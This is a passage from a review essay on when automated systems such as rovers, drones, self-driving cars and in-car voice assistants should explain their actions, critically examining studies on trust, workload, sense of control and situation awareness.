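This condition can fail because a new fact may make an earlier step look wrong. If the rover mentioned at step 3 that the crater has a charging station, but not that the station is very slow, the supervisor would wonder why the rover had recharged before leaving. The method therefore searches for a way to divide the explanation that avoids such surprises. A simpler method explains only the next action, on the assumption that busy people don't look back at earlier steps. Several plans may be equally good, so the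 last method requires the robot's plan to match any one that the person might expect.

All three methods give each part of an explanation during the task, before the action it explains. Zakershahrak and colleagues tested them with people in a simulated rover task and measured workload with the NASA-TLX. Participants found the explanations in parts less mentally demanding than the baselines and much preferred them. The group also found the methods computationally efficient on ten problems from two standard planning domains, but this test did not measure the supervisor's performance.

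This is more direct evidence on timing than the transparency experiments offer, but it concerns workload and preference, not situation awareness or control. Timing may also not be the only thing that changed, because the methods determine which facts the robot mentions and in what order. They may reduce workload partly by leaving something out.

Explaining in parts can also take away a supervisor's chance to intervene. In the researchers' example, a voice assistant helps a man called Mark get ready for an early meeting. It first tells him that there are no coffee beans, then suggests a light breakfast and a packed lunch. It waits until he has made the lunch to tell him that his car is broken and he should call a taxi. This is easier to follow than a list of problems at breakfast, but if no taxi is free for an hour, Mark would have been better off hearing about the car first. A robot could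 avoid this by announcing at the start any fact that its supervisor may need time to act on, and leaving the rest until the relevant step.

### Taking over a drone within seconds

Sometimes a supervisor has not been following the system closely and has to catch up quickly. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*. They recruited 400 people online, and drone experience was not required. Each participant watched ten videos in which a drone flew by itself for 20 to 30 seconds and then ran into a problem. A beep signalled a takeover request, the video continued for 10 seconds, and participants then had up to 7 seconds to choose one of six responses, such as descending or landing immediately.

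The study mainly compared three kinds of request, each given to a different group of 80 people. One group heard only beeps. Another heard beeps and saw the display highlight the icons that showed the cause of the problem, such as wind speed and altitude. The third group saw the highlighted icons and heard a sentence saying that the drone was flying very high in strong wind. Without this information, someone who saw a mountain ahead might have sent the drone up into even stronger wind.

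Across all 20 scenarios, participants chose a correct response in 49 per cent of cases with beeps alone, 51 per cent with highlighted icons and 57 per cent with icons and speech. The researchers then excluded seven scenarios in which noticing the problem did not lead to the right response. In the remaining 13, the figures were 49, 57 and 68 per cent, and icons and speech did significantly better than each of the other two requests. This evidence is weaker than a test on all 20 scenarios would have been, because the researchers chose which ones to exclude after seeing the results.

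People who got both icons and speech also felt they had recognised the critical situation better than people who heard only beeps, though not significantly better than those who saw the icons alone. They did not find the solution significantly more obvious. These ratings measure how aware participants felt, and the study had no freeze test, which pauses the task to check what participants know.

Every request allowed 10 seconds for information and 7 for a decision, so the study does not show how early an explanation should come. It did test shorter messages. Fragments such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" took 2.1 seconds, compared with 3.2 for a full sentence, but participants were neither faster nor more accurate with them. They had little use for the extra second because they typically responded within about 3 of the 7 seconds available. A shorter message might matter more in a car about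 to hit something. Another version highlighted each icon only when the voice mentioned it. According to the abstract, this slowed people down, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.063).

The published percentages imply that in the seven excluded scenarios, participants were right only about 38 per cent of the time with icons and speech, compared with 49 per cent with beeps alone. This comparison is approximate because the paper gives the same figure for beeps in the full set and in the subset. In five of the seven, the drone had a damaged camera or propeller and an obstacle in its path. Many participants chose to land, although an icon showed that landing was impossible there. The request had not highlighted that icon because it was unrelated to the cause of the problem. Participants had understood what was wrong but not what would happen if they tried to land. Gundappa and colleagues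 suggest that a takeover request should also highlight information relevant to the operator's possible responses.

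## Self-driving cars that explain a manoeuvre before or after it

Driving studies have compared explanations before and after an action more directly than studies of unmanned vehicles have. In a typical experiment, a simulated car brakes, changes lanes or takes another route, and a voice gives the reason shortly before or after. In this section, "before" and "after" refer to one such manoeuvre unless the text names a different event. If the task is taken to be the whole drive, all of these explanations come during it.

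The experiments that measured drivers' sense of control compared an early explanation with none. The main experiment to compare early explanations with late ones measured trust, preference, workload and anxiety, but not sense of control.

### Voice alerts before automatic braking

Researchers at Stanford University argued that a car that acts on its own should give drivers "feedforward", meaning information about an action before it happens, because feedback comes too late for them to prepare. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested what such a message should contain. They had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked automatically when something like a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, each of three groups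 of 16 heard a different message, while a fourth group heard none:

- "Car is braking", which gives only the action (the researchers call this a "how" message)
- "Obstacle ahead", which gives only the reason (a "why" message)
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", which gives both

Drivers who heard the reason, with or without the action, rated the car more highly on a scale that combined adjectives such as "intelligent" and "reliable" (24.3 points against 21.4, F(1,60) = 4.79, p < .05). Drivers felt most positive when they heard only the reason and least positive when they heard both the reason and the action. But those who heard both drove most safely, running off the edge of the road 1.1 times on average, compared with 2.8 times for those who heard only the action ("Car is braking").

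The evidence for an effect on driving is weaker than it first appears. Koo and colleagues analysed six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding, and found a significant effect only for running off the road. That effect (p ≈ .011) would not be significant after a standard correction for six tests. The printed p-value for drivers' feelings appears to be wrong, because it is given as below .001 but the reported test statistic, F(1,60) = 5.90, corresponds to about .02.

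Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was responsible, so they became passive and paid less attention even to steering, which was still their job. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) describes the same drivers as trying to take control back from a car they did not understand. These accounts of how the drivers felt are nearly opposite, and the results cannot show which is right because the experiment did not measure sense of control.

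The length of the message may also have mattered. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds, so a message that starts one second before the car brakes ends in time. The combined message takes 2.8 seconds, and the word "obstacle" comes 2 seconds in, when the car has been braking for a second. These times are estimates, but they suggest that the group with the fullest explanation heard the reason during the manoeuvre. Koo and colleagues attribute the group's negative feelings to having too much information to process, but hearing the reason late could also have contributed.

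### More sense of control than with no alert

Two years later, the Stanford group compared automatic braking with and without a voice alert that announced it. *Understanding driver responses to voice alerts of autonomous car operations* (Koo, Shin and colleagues, 2016) reports that the alert strongly affected how drivers experienced the drive and responded to the car. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) summarises the effects in more detail. When an alert gave the reason before the car acted, drivers had a stronger sense of control, were more alert, felt less anxious and liked the car better.

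The lead author's dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* (Koo, 2014), reports the same pattern in four experiments. Two used voice alerts in a simulator, and two used a visual display in a real car on public roads. Both kinds of advance alert increased drivers' sense of control, alertness and trust, and reduced their anxiety. The road tests show that the effect does not depend on a simulator. However, the simulator experiments probably overlap with the published ones, so the dissertation should not count as an independent replication.

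This is the most direct evidence that explaining a manoeuvre in advance makes drivers feel more in control. But the 2016 experiment compared an alert with no alert, so it does not show that the timing was responsible. A message one second after braking, or a simple tone before it, might also have raised drivers' sense of control. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need to add a group that hears the same message after braking and another that hears only a tone before it.

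A stronger sense of control also does not mean that drivers had more actual control over the braking. If the alert came roughly as late as in the earlier experiment, drivers had about a second to hear it, decide and act, whereas people in the drone study typically took about three seconds just to choose a response. An alert could still help a driver brace, or steer better while the car slowed down.

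### Four drives at the University of Michigan

Du and colleagues compared explanations given before a manoeuvre with explanations given after it. Their 32 participants, whose average age was 27, sat in a Nissan Versa surrounded by screens. The car simulated level 4 automation, which does all of the driving and does not need a person to take over. The researchers told participants that they did not need to watch the road and would be unable to take the wheel once the automation was on.

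Each participant took four drives of 6 to 8 minutes. In each drive, the car did three unexpected but reasonable things:

| Drive | When the car explained | What it did | Example of a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | never | rerouted around roadworks; slowed for a swerving vehicle; changed lanes for a parked police car | (none) |
| Before | 7 seconds before the manoeuvre | slowed for an oversized vehicle; rerouted around heavy traffic; stopped for an approaching police car | "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." |
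| After | within 1 second after the manoeuvre | changed lanes for a parked police car; changed lanes for an abruptly stopped truck; rerouted around a hazard | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Approval request | before the manoeuvre; 7 seconds later it asked for permission | pulled over for an approaching police car; rerouted because of unclear lane markings; slowed for a vehicle with hazard lights | "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" |

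In the fourth type of drive, participants answered aloud, and the car did not carry out a manoeuvre they refused. The researchers varied the order of the four drives across participants.

After each drive, participants rated their trust in the car, their anxiety and their workload. They also rated how well eight adjectives, such as "helpful" and "efficient", described the car, and the average of these ratings was the measure of preference. At the end, they ranked the four drives by trust.

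Participants had no control over the manoeuvres in the first three drives. Seven seconds may be long enough to react to a message, but only the approval request let participants change what the car did. The experiment could therefore have shown whether an early explanation creates a sense of control without actual control, but the researchers did not ask participants whether they felt in control.

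### How the four drives compared

| Measure | Overall test | Significant differences between drives |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | F(3,93) = 4.81, p = .008 | before was higher than no explanation (p = .013), after (p = .018) and approval request (p = .04) |
| Trust ranking (1st to 4th) | χ²(3) = 49.46, p < .001 | before and approval request both ranked above no explanation and after |
| Preference (1 to 7) | F(3,93) = 3.66, p = .027 | before was higher than no explanation (p = .013) and approval request (p = .031) |
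| Workload (0 to 20) | F(3,93) = 2.23, p = .09 | none |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | F(3,93) = 0.53, p = .67 | none |

Participants trusted the car most when it explained itself before the manoeuvre. The type of drive accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in trust ratings and 11 per cent in preference, calculated from the test statistics and excluding stable differences between people. Du and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the average of the "before" and "after" drives and the drives with no explanation (p = .48). They conclude that an explanation raises trust only if the car gives it before acting.

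In the comparisons the paper lists, participants preferred explanations before a manoeuvre to no explanation and to the approval request, but it lists no significant difference in preference between explanations before and after. The paper reports that the data supported its prediction that participants would prefer the earlier explanation, but the result is less clear than its summary suggests.

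The findings on trust and preference are also hardly separate. The trust questionnaire asked about competence, reliability and dependability, and the preference questionnaire asked whether the car was effective, reliable and dependable. The two scores had a correlation of 0.78, and the researchers acknowledge the overlap.

Timing may still affect anxiety and workload, even though the study found no difference in either. Across all drives, anxiety averaged 2.6 on a scale that starts at 1, and workload averaged 3.5 out of 20, so neither had much room to fall. The sample was also small. By a rough calculation, a study of 32 people has only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two drives after correcting for all six possible pairs. The paper's discussion still mentions lower workload and anxiety as benefits of explaining early, which the statistics do not support.

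The Stanford experiment did find less anxiety with an early alert. Du and colleagues suggest this was because the Stanford drivers were driving the car themselves, so they could easily feel that the automatic braking conflicted with what they were doing. The Michigan participants had no driving to do, so they may have had less to be anxious about. If so, early explanations may reduce anxiety mainly when a person and a machine share the driving.

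### Why might an early explanation earn more trust?

Du and colleagues based their predictions on uncertainty reduction theory, which was developed to explain conversations between strangers. They predicted that any explanation would increase trust, an early one would increase it more, and a chance to refuse would increase it most. The trust ratings supported only the prediction about early explanations.

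A simpler explanation is that the late messages often contained little new information. By the time the car announced "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes", participants could have seen the truck and watched the car steer around it. They could work out the reason themselves, as could a robot's operator who is told that the robot turned to avoid a collision. The same information helps participants predict the lane change when the car gives it seven seconds earlier.

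Rerouting is different because a passenger can't see why a car has left its planned route, so "Rerouted. Identified road obstruction" would still be informative a second later. If the value of an explanation depends on what the person already knows, a late explanation should do better for changes of route than for changes of lane. The experiment can't test this because participants rated whole drives, each including both kinds of event, but a study that collected ratings after each manoeuvre could.

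### A car that asks for permission

Participants had more actual control in the drive with the approval request than in any other drive, but they did not rate that car as more trustworthy than the silent one. They also rated it as less intelligent than the car that only announced its actions (p = .041). Du and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the car asked because it could not decide for itself, or that they found the decisions burdensome. Average workload was higher with the approval request, although not significantly.

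The questions themselves probably contributed. One was "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?", which has only one sensible answer. A human driver who asked a passenger this would also seem less competent. It would make more sense for a car to ask whether to take a faster motorway or a quieter road, because it may have less information than the passenger about what she wants.

Participants also had to answer approval requests without any chance of preventing a mistake, because the simulated car never proposed a bad manoeuvre. An experimenter could measure the benefit of a veto by having the car propose some bad manoeuvres, as Mercado and colleagues did with plans for unmanned vehicles.

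Yet when participants ranked the four drives at the end, they placed the one with the approval request significantly above both the silent drive and the one with late explanations, and not significantly below the one with early explanations (p = .31). Du and colleagues suggest that participants had a different idea of trust in mind from the one in the questionnaire. The wording of the ranking question may also have affected the result. It asked participants to rank four "methods" by how much they trusted the car given how it provided information, and it described one as including "spoken input deciding vehicle action". Participants may have ranked the idea of having a say above their actual experience of being asked.

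Rankings can also make small differences look large, because someone who trusts all four cars almost equally must still put one of them last. Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations and Expectations*, published preliminary results from eight participants that illustrate this. The average trust rating was 5.9 for the early explanation and 5.6 for each of the other three drives. The average ranks were much further apart:

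| Drive | Average trust rating | Average trust rank |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Approval request | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| After | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| No explanation | 5.6 | 3.3 |

None of these differences was significant with so few people, and Haspiel and colleagues explicitly draw no conclusions from them. The rankings suggest that people choosing between cars might want one that asks for their approval, even if being asked does not make them trust it more during the drive. A direct question about sense of control would have helped to interpret this. Being asked may not have increased it, since approving the computer's manoeuvres in the flight simulator did not give people a strong sense of agency.

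### Different drives, different events

The most serious problem with the Michigan experiment is that the car met different events in each drive. The two lane changes in the "after" drive may have reduced participants' trust more than slowing down did in the "before" drive, regardless of when the car explained them. The silent drive included a swerving vehicle ahead, which may also have unsettled participants.

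The researchers balanced the order of the drives and of the types of event, but this does not solve the problem, because every participant got the early explanations with the same three events. With four sets of events and four ways of explaining, they could have rotated the sets so that a quarter of the participants heard the early explanation with the truck, another quarter with the oversized vehicle, and so on. Any remaining difference between the explanations would then be much easier to attribute to the explanations themselves.

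Two events occurred in two drives each: a parked police car in the silent and "after" drives, and an approaching police car in the "before" and approval drives. But no event occurred in both a drive with an early explanation and a drive with a late one, which is the comparison that matters most for timing.

All of these experiments also used young participants. The students in the first Stanford experiment were 18 to 27, and Koo and colleagues note that older drivers may perceive and react more slowly and so need more warning. Participants also had less reason to be anxious than in a real car, because nobody can get hurt in a simulator and the Michigan simulator did not move.

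Finally, the Michigan car never made a mistake, so the experiment shows only that early explanations went with higher trust in a car that worked well. It did not test whether they would help people notice errors. More trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable, and a passenger who trusts a car more because it announces its manoeuvres in a calm voice may also be slower to object when it announces a wrong one.

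Avetisyan and colleagues cite the preliminary results and the full experiment together as showing that explanations before an action promote more trust. The two should probably count as one study, because the eight participants in the preliminary results went through the same four conditions in the same simulator and were most likely the first of the 32 in the full experiment.

### Explaining a takeover request afterwards

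Du and colleagues also use timing to explain why earlier studies had conflicting results. They argue that explanations raised trust when the car gave them before it acted, as in the Stanford studies and a 2017 experiment by Forster, Naujoks and Neukum, but not when it gave them afterwards. But their summary of the literature lists only two experiments under trust. In Forster and colleagues' experiment, participants gave better trust ratings to an interface that announced and explained the car's next action in speech. In the other, by Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018), the car gave explanations afterwards and trust did not rise. The Stanford results support the argument only if acceptance of the car counts as trust.

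Körber and his colleagues studied requests from a simulated car for the driver to take over, rather than surprising manoeuvres by the car itself. Each of the 40 participants experienced three takeovers, whose causes varied in how obvious they were. Only half of the participants then received an explanation of why the car had handed over control. Because such an explanation comes after the takeover, it can at best prepare the driver for the next one.

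The explanations had no overall effect on trust or acceptance, but with 20 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. After a takeover caused by roadworks, the group with explanations trusted the car less than before, while the other group's trust did not change. This drop may have been reasonable, because those drivers had learned that the car could not cope with roadworks, and Chen and colleagues' model of transparency would predict less trust in that case.

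Participants who received explanations did report greater perceived understanding of the system and of the reasons for the takeovers. Later papers tend to drop the word "perceived". Avetisyan and colleagues, for example, write that the explanations improved participants' understanding of how the system behaves. The study should not count as evidence of better situation awareness either, because these ratings do not measure what drivers knew about the traffic. A driver can feel sure that she understood why the car handed over control without having noticed a motorcycle behind her.

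The experiment also had no group that heard the reason in advance, so it cannot show that an earlier explanation would have worked better. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (2021), 23 participants preferred advance notice of a handover, combined with a spoken explanation, over a conventional takeover request. The practical argument for advance notice, however, concerns actual control rather than preference, because a driver who knows roadworks are coming has more time to put down her phone and look at the road.

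### Later experiments

Between 2023 and 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Michigan comparison. Since 2019, researchers have more often varied what cars explain and how, as in the experiments on unmanned vehicles.

The largest of these experiments did test situation awareness. Avetisyan and colleagues ran it online, showing 340 people in the United States videos of six driving situations. The explanations followed Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The simplest gave only what the car had detected, such as a pedestrian. The next added what this meant, for instance that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the fullest added what could happen if the car did not react. Some participants only read the explanations, some also heard them, and a control group received none. When the videos froze, participants answered one question at each level, such as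 which road user was in front of the car.

The researchers report that the explanations improved situation awareness. Trust was highest with explanations at the second level. Workload was also highest at that level, possibly because participants were working out what the information meant. These results support explaining what a detected object means as well as naming it. They do not support any particular timing, because the experiment did not vary when explanations were given, and participants watching a video could not have intervened.

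*Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (Schneider, 2025) reports four experiments on passengers of fully autonomous cars, which may have no wheel or pedals. The cars used light, sound, text, augmented reality or touch to communicate what they perceived and intended. In the first three experiments, this communication made passengers feel safer and more in control, and helped them understand the car. These findings extend the Stanford result to people who can't drive the car, and make it more plausible that information can increase people's sense of control without increasing their actual control. However, they concern transparency in general and don't compare explanations before a manoeuvre with explanations after it.

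In the fourth experiment, the car failed in ways that were not dangerous, and there were limits to what communication could do. Schneider concludes that such situations need other approaches. For instance, if a car stops behind a delivery van and will not drive on, a passenger who knows why still needs a way to make it move or to call someone who can.

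## In-car assistants that report each step, and when they should stay silent

The cars in those experiments explained their own driving, usually one manoeuvre at a time. A voice assistant built on a language model can also do other tasks for the driver, such as finding an address in an email and planning a route there with a charging stop. This can take most of a minute, so the assistant can either report along the way or work silently and give one answer at the end. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Here, "during" and "at the end" refer to the whole task.

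### One errand, reported or silent

The researchers seated 45 employees of an automotive company in a stationary mock-up of a car. Participants read a request aloud from a screen, and a prototype answered with prepared messages at fixed times, modelled on a working assistant that the team had built earlier. One version gave a report every 5 seconds. The other made a clicking sound, displayed a message that it was planning, and then said nothing until it had the full answer. For the longer of two requests, they ran like this:

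| Seconds | Reporting version | Silent version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | asks for a moment | |
| 10 | has found Lukas Bergheim in the contacts | |
| 15 | has found his address in an email | |
| 20 | is checking the battery | |
| 25 | is looking for a charger because the battery will run low | |
| 30 | has added a charging stop | |
| 33 | | begins the full answer |
| 35 | begins a short summary | |
| 45 | finishes | finishes |

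The shorter request, for a route to work with a stop at a fast-food restaurant, took 26 seconds and included three reports. Each participant made both requests to both versions, once while parked and once during simulated driving, for a total of eight trials. Participants drove by clicking a mouse to keep a simulated car in its lane, because the mock-up's steering wheel did not work.

Three of the six reports in the table come after the step they describe, but all of them come before the assistant starts the navigation. In a real car, that could give the driver time to correct a mistake. If the assistant picked the wrong Mr Bergheim, the driver would hear the name after 10 seconds, before the assistant planned a charging stop on the way to the wrong house. With the silent version, the driver would hear it after 33 seconds. The experiment could not test this advantage because the messages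 followed a fixed script.

### What the reports improved

Participants rated the reporting version better on all four outcomes:

| Measure | Average change with reports | Effect size ($d_z$) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed (1 to 7) | +1.2 | 1.01 | < .001 |
| User experience (three scales, −3 to +3) | +0.35 to +0.73 | 0.54 overall | .002 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | +0.3 | 0.38 | .042 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | −4.4 | −0.26 | .034 |

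The average changes are the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals. The effect size $d_z$ is the average difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences. The published values differ slightly from those calculated from the test statistics (1.14, 0.49, 0.31 and −0.33), but have the same order of magnitude.

The effect on perceived speed is large, although both versions took the same time. The reports also seemed to make a longer wait easier to bear. The speed rating was 0.48 points lower for the 45-second errand than for the 26-second one with the silent version, but only 0.22 points lower with the reporting version. The evidence for this difference was statistically borderline (p = .049 for an interaction that also involved driving).

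The effects on trust and workload are much less certain, because neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes. Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the reports to increase workload, since drivers had to listen more often. Workload fell instead, mainly because of lower frustration, while mental demand and time pressure did not differ significantly. The reports may therefore have made the wait less annoying without making the errand easier to follow.

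Part of the benefit could come from hearing anything at all. With the silent version, participants waited 18 or 33 seconds for the first spoken word. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of what the reports said, because no version simply said "working on it" every few seconds. The researchers left that version out because earlier studies had already shown that such signals make waits feel shorter. They argue that reports with real content do more, and cite a study in which people trusted a system more when it justified a delay than when it only announced one.

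### Did the drivers have more control?

Participants rated the reporting version 0.4 points higher on dependability (p = .019, $d_z$ = 0.47), a user-experience scale that the paper describes as covering perceived control and predictability. This was the experiment's closest measure of sense of control. The result is a hint that step reports can strengthen that sense, but a driver could also give a higher rating because the next message was easy to predict. The experiment had no separate rating of sense of control and did not measure situation awareness.

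Drivers had the same actual control over the errand with both versions, since the script continued regardless. The largest improvement in user experience was 0.73 points, on a scale for how well the assistant detects and handles risks. That rating was also an impression, which the experiment did not check against mistakes that drivers could have caught.

The study did not measure driving performance either, so nobody knows whether participants drifted further out of their lane while the assistant was talking. Workload ratings can't replace that measurement because, as Kirmayr and colleagues point out, drivers consistently underestimate how much distractions affect them. The lane-keeping task may also have been too easy to reveal a problem, since participants did not report significantly more workload when driving than when parked (p = .053).

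The researchers could answer these questions with the same mock-up if they recorded the drift during each report, paused the task to ask SAGAT questions about situation awareness, and occasionally had the assistant choose the wrong contact.

### Less detail as the assistant proves reliable

After the eight trials, the researchers interviewed all 45 participants about how such an assistant should behave over months of use. Most wanted plenty of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable. One said, "With more trust, it can say less." They also wanted it to remember their earlier choices so it would ask fewer questions about familiar errands.

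Participants wanted even a trusted assistant to return to more detail when a request was new, ambiguous or risky. They wanted it to ask before contacting someone or dealing with an email, but for a fast-food stop it could pick the faster option without asking. They disagreed about what it should report while music or a podcast was playing or passengers were in the car. Some wanted a single summary, others still wanted every report, and many wanted a mute button.

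These are predictions by people who had used a scripted prototype for less than an hour. No participant used an assistant that became quieter over several weeks, so the study doesn't show whether drivers would still notice its mistakes after that. Participants tied the reduction in reporting to good results, but an assistant can get a hundred addresses right and still be bad at choosing a charger.

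Kirmayr and colleagues suggest that an assistant could estimate its demonstrated reliability from how often the driver accepts, corrects or interrupts what it does. But a driver who has stopped listening also accepts everything, so an assistant that counted acceptance as success would give less information to the driver who was following least. Corrections are better evidence, but only if the driver had a fair chance to spot the mistake. Current language models estimate their confidence poorly, as the researchers note, so the assistant can't simply rely on its own confidence to decide when a request is ambiguous.

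They expect their advice to hold for tasks that take up to about a minute. An agent that researches a question for half an hour would overwhelm people if it reported every few seconds, and browser agents that report each step raise the same problem.

### Which traffic scenes call for an explanation?

An assistant can also send fewer messages by explaining only what people want explained. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people, most of them students, to watch 38 short dashcam videos and imagine that they were passengers in a self-driving car. After each video, participants rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation would have been.

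Average ratings for the scenes ranged from 2.27 to 8.22. People also disagreed widely about the same scene, with an average standard deviation of almost 3 points. They agreed most about a video with sudden braking and least about one in which the car gradually sped up. The researchers classed some participants as aggressive drivers, for example because they said they often changed lanes unnecessarily. These participants gave ratings 18 per cent lower than cautious drivers did.

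This study offers only thin evidence that people want explanations mainly in near-crashes, although later papers cite it as showing this. Near-crash scenes had the strongest correlation with the ratings of any type of scene, but it was only 0.18, which corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. The correlation was 0.12 for lane changes, 0.11 for slowing down, and almost zero for scenes with pedestrians or stop signs.

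A near-crash is also when a car has the least time to explain its actions in advance. Participants gave their ratings after the video, so they may have wanted to know afterwards why the car had braked so hard. They did not say when the car should have explained it.

Shen and colleagues then had five students mark the moment for an explanation in 1,103 videos. They asked only for moments before the car acted, citing a preliminary report by Haspiel and colleagues on eight people that found more trust when explanations came early. The marked videos are useful for training software, but they aren't further evidence for explaining early, because the students couldn't choose a later moment.

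The researchers used the videos to train a model that uses the last four seconds of video to predict whether an explanation is needed now. Given one moment that needed an explanation and one that did not, the model at its best setting would rank them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A car that relied on it would often speak needlessly or miss a moment that needed an explanation.

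Evidence from real roads also favours selective explanations. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on passengers in traffic, with an experimenter standing in for part of the automated system. Passengers preferred explanations in critical and risky traffic to a continuous stream of information, according to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024). The road study's abstract also links explanations to a greater sense of control and less anxiety, but as the reason for the research, not as a result.

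*TimelyTale*, by Kim, Hwang and colleagues in the same group, presents a dataset for predicting when passengers want an explanation and makes a similar argument about sense of control and situation awareness. A car that could predict this would annoy its passengers less, but it might not keep them informed, because people can only wonder about things they have noticed. A passenger absorbed in a film may feel no need for an explanation even though the car has just left the planned route. In Shen's experiment, participants who had paid more attention to a video rated an explanation as slightly more necessary (r = 0.19).

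### How much notice does a distracted person need?

If a message is meant to help someone act, it has to come early enough for a person who is looking elsewhere. A model called SEEV, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed to predict where people such as pilots look, offers a way to think about this. In its simplest form, the attention $A$ that a place attracts is

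$$A = w_S S - w_E E + w_X X + w_V V$$

- $S$, salience, is how much the place stands out.
- $E$, effort, is how hard it is to look there.
- $X$, expectancy, is how often new information appears there.
- $V$, value, is how much that information matters to the person's task.

The weights $w$ set how strongly each factor counts. Suppose a line of text appears on the dashboard while a passenger is watching a film. The text barely stands out, he has to look up and refocus to read it, the dashboard rarely shows anything new, and the car doesn't need his help. All four factors make him more likely to keep watching the film, so he will probably see the message late or not at all. A flashing icon would raise the salience, and a spoken message would spare him the effort of looking. Without either, the car would have to give the message earlier so that he has time to notice it.

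Bairy and Schwammberger, who helped develop the formula that defines explanation timing, had worked with others to predict, using the SEEV attention model, that people need about 3 seconds between an explanation and the action. In *Timing Matters* (2025), Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues tested this prediction with a computer game. Seventeen players, with an average age of 45, first responded to colour words so that the researchers could measure their basic reaction times. They then had to collect coins of the colour named in a brief cue, despite distractions. They took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the cue, and rated the mental demand and time pressure as moderate on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

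Bairy and colleagues see the result as close to their prediction. The abstract reports no comparison between lead times, so the result does not show that 3 seconds is the best one. The average response time is also a poor target when slow responses matter. If response times followed a bell curve around 2.58 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds (a figure invented for illustration), a notice of 3 seconds would be enough in about 70 per cent of cases, and covering 95 per cent would take about 3.9 seconds.

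The experiment was meant to address how the best timing changes with workload, but the abstract describes no conditions with higher or lower workload. It reports that players who felt more mental demand also reported more effort and frustration, which would also happen if some people found the game harder than others. The cues only told players which coins to collect. A driver who hears why the car is about to brake has to understand the reason and decide whether to do anything, which probably takes longer. The 7 seconds of notice in the Michigan simulator leave more time for that.

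### Speaking now, later or not at all

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), a paper on AI agents that help with driving, lists when to ask, assist or remain silent as an open problem. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When 2Talk*, studied part of this problem with 41 people riding in the passenger seat of a self-driving car in virtual reality. The car spoke as soon as anything happened in one set of rides, while in the other it spoke at once, spoke 20 seconds later or said nothing, under a selective policy.

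The researchers made these decisions for the car before recruiting anyone. They fixed one choice for each of six situations, based on what the rider could see on the road and whether the information would still be useful later. They also had riders watch the road, count things on a phone with regular breaks, or watch a video on the phone without breaks. For situations where the car spoke in both sets of rides, it used the same recording.

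After each event, riders rated how appropriate the car's communication was, how much it interrupted them, how useful it was and how much they trusted the decision to speak or stay silent. Each cell shows the average rating when the car always spoke at once, followed by the average under the selective policy. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Event and activity | Selective policy | Appropriate (1 to 7) | Interrupting (1 to 7) | Useful (1 to 7) |
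|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49* | 4.71 / 2.39* |
| Roadworks, watching the road | silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63* | 3.85 / 2.51* |
| Emergency vehicle, phone task with breaks | at once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46* | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time, phone task with breaks | 20 seconds later | 4.17 / 5.20* | 4.02 / 2.56* | 3.98 / 4.22 |
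| Blocked drop-off point, video | 20 seconds later | 4.05 / 5.00* | 4.34 / 2.51* | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown, video | silent | 3.68 / 5.20* | 4.39 / 2.20* | 3.56 / 2.44* |

The two delayed messages are the clearest success. Riders found them more appropriate and less interrupting, and not significantly less useful. Silence also received lower interruption ratings, but this is less impressive because a silent car has little chance to interrupt. For the pedestrian and the roadworks, riders rated the car's communication as much less useful and no more appropriate when it stayed silent, even though they were watching the road and could see what was happening.

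For the emergency vehicle, the car gave the same message at the same moment in both sets of rides, yet the interruption ratings differed by 0.56 points. A difference of half a point in this study therefore shouldn't be taken too seriously. The other differences in interruption are all at least 1.4 points, so they are probably real.

Average trust in the car's decision to speak or stay silent was practically identical under the two policies (4.95 and 4.96), but riders who trusted automated vehicles before the experiment favoured the selective policy much more than those who did not. The correlation between prior trust and how much more appropriate riders found the selective policy was 0.79. This fits with Kirmayr's participants wanting more detail until they trust the assistant, although here the riders differed in trust from the start.

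Written answers after the rides help to explain the disagreement. One rider wanted "fewer messages when I am already visually monitoring the event." Another felt that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." For the second rider, a message about a pedestrian in plain view was still useful, because she could see the pedestrian but not whether the car had detected him. Several riders suggested a short acknowledgement, with details later if needed, but Hamid and colleagues did not test this option.

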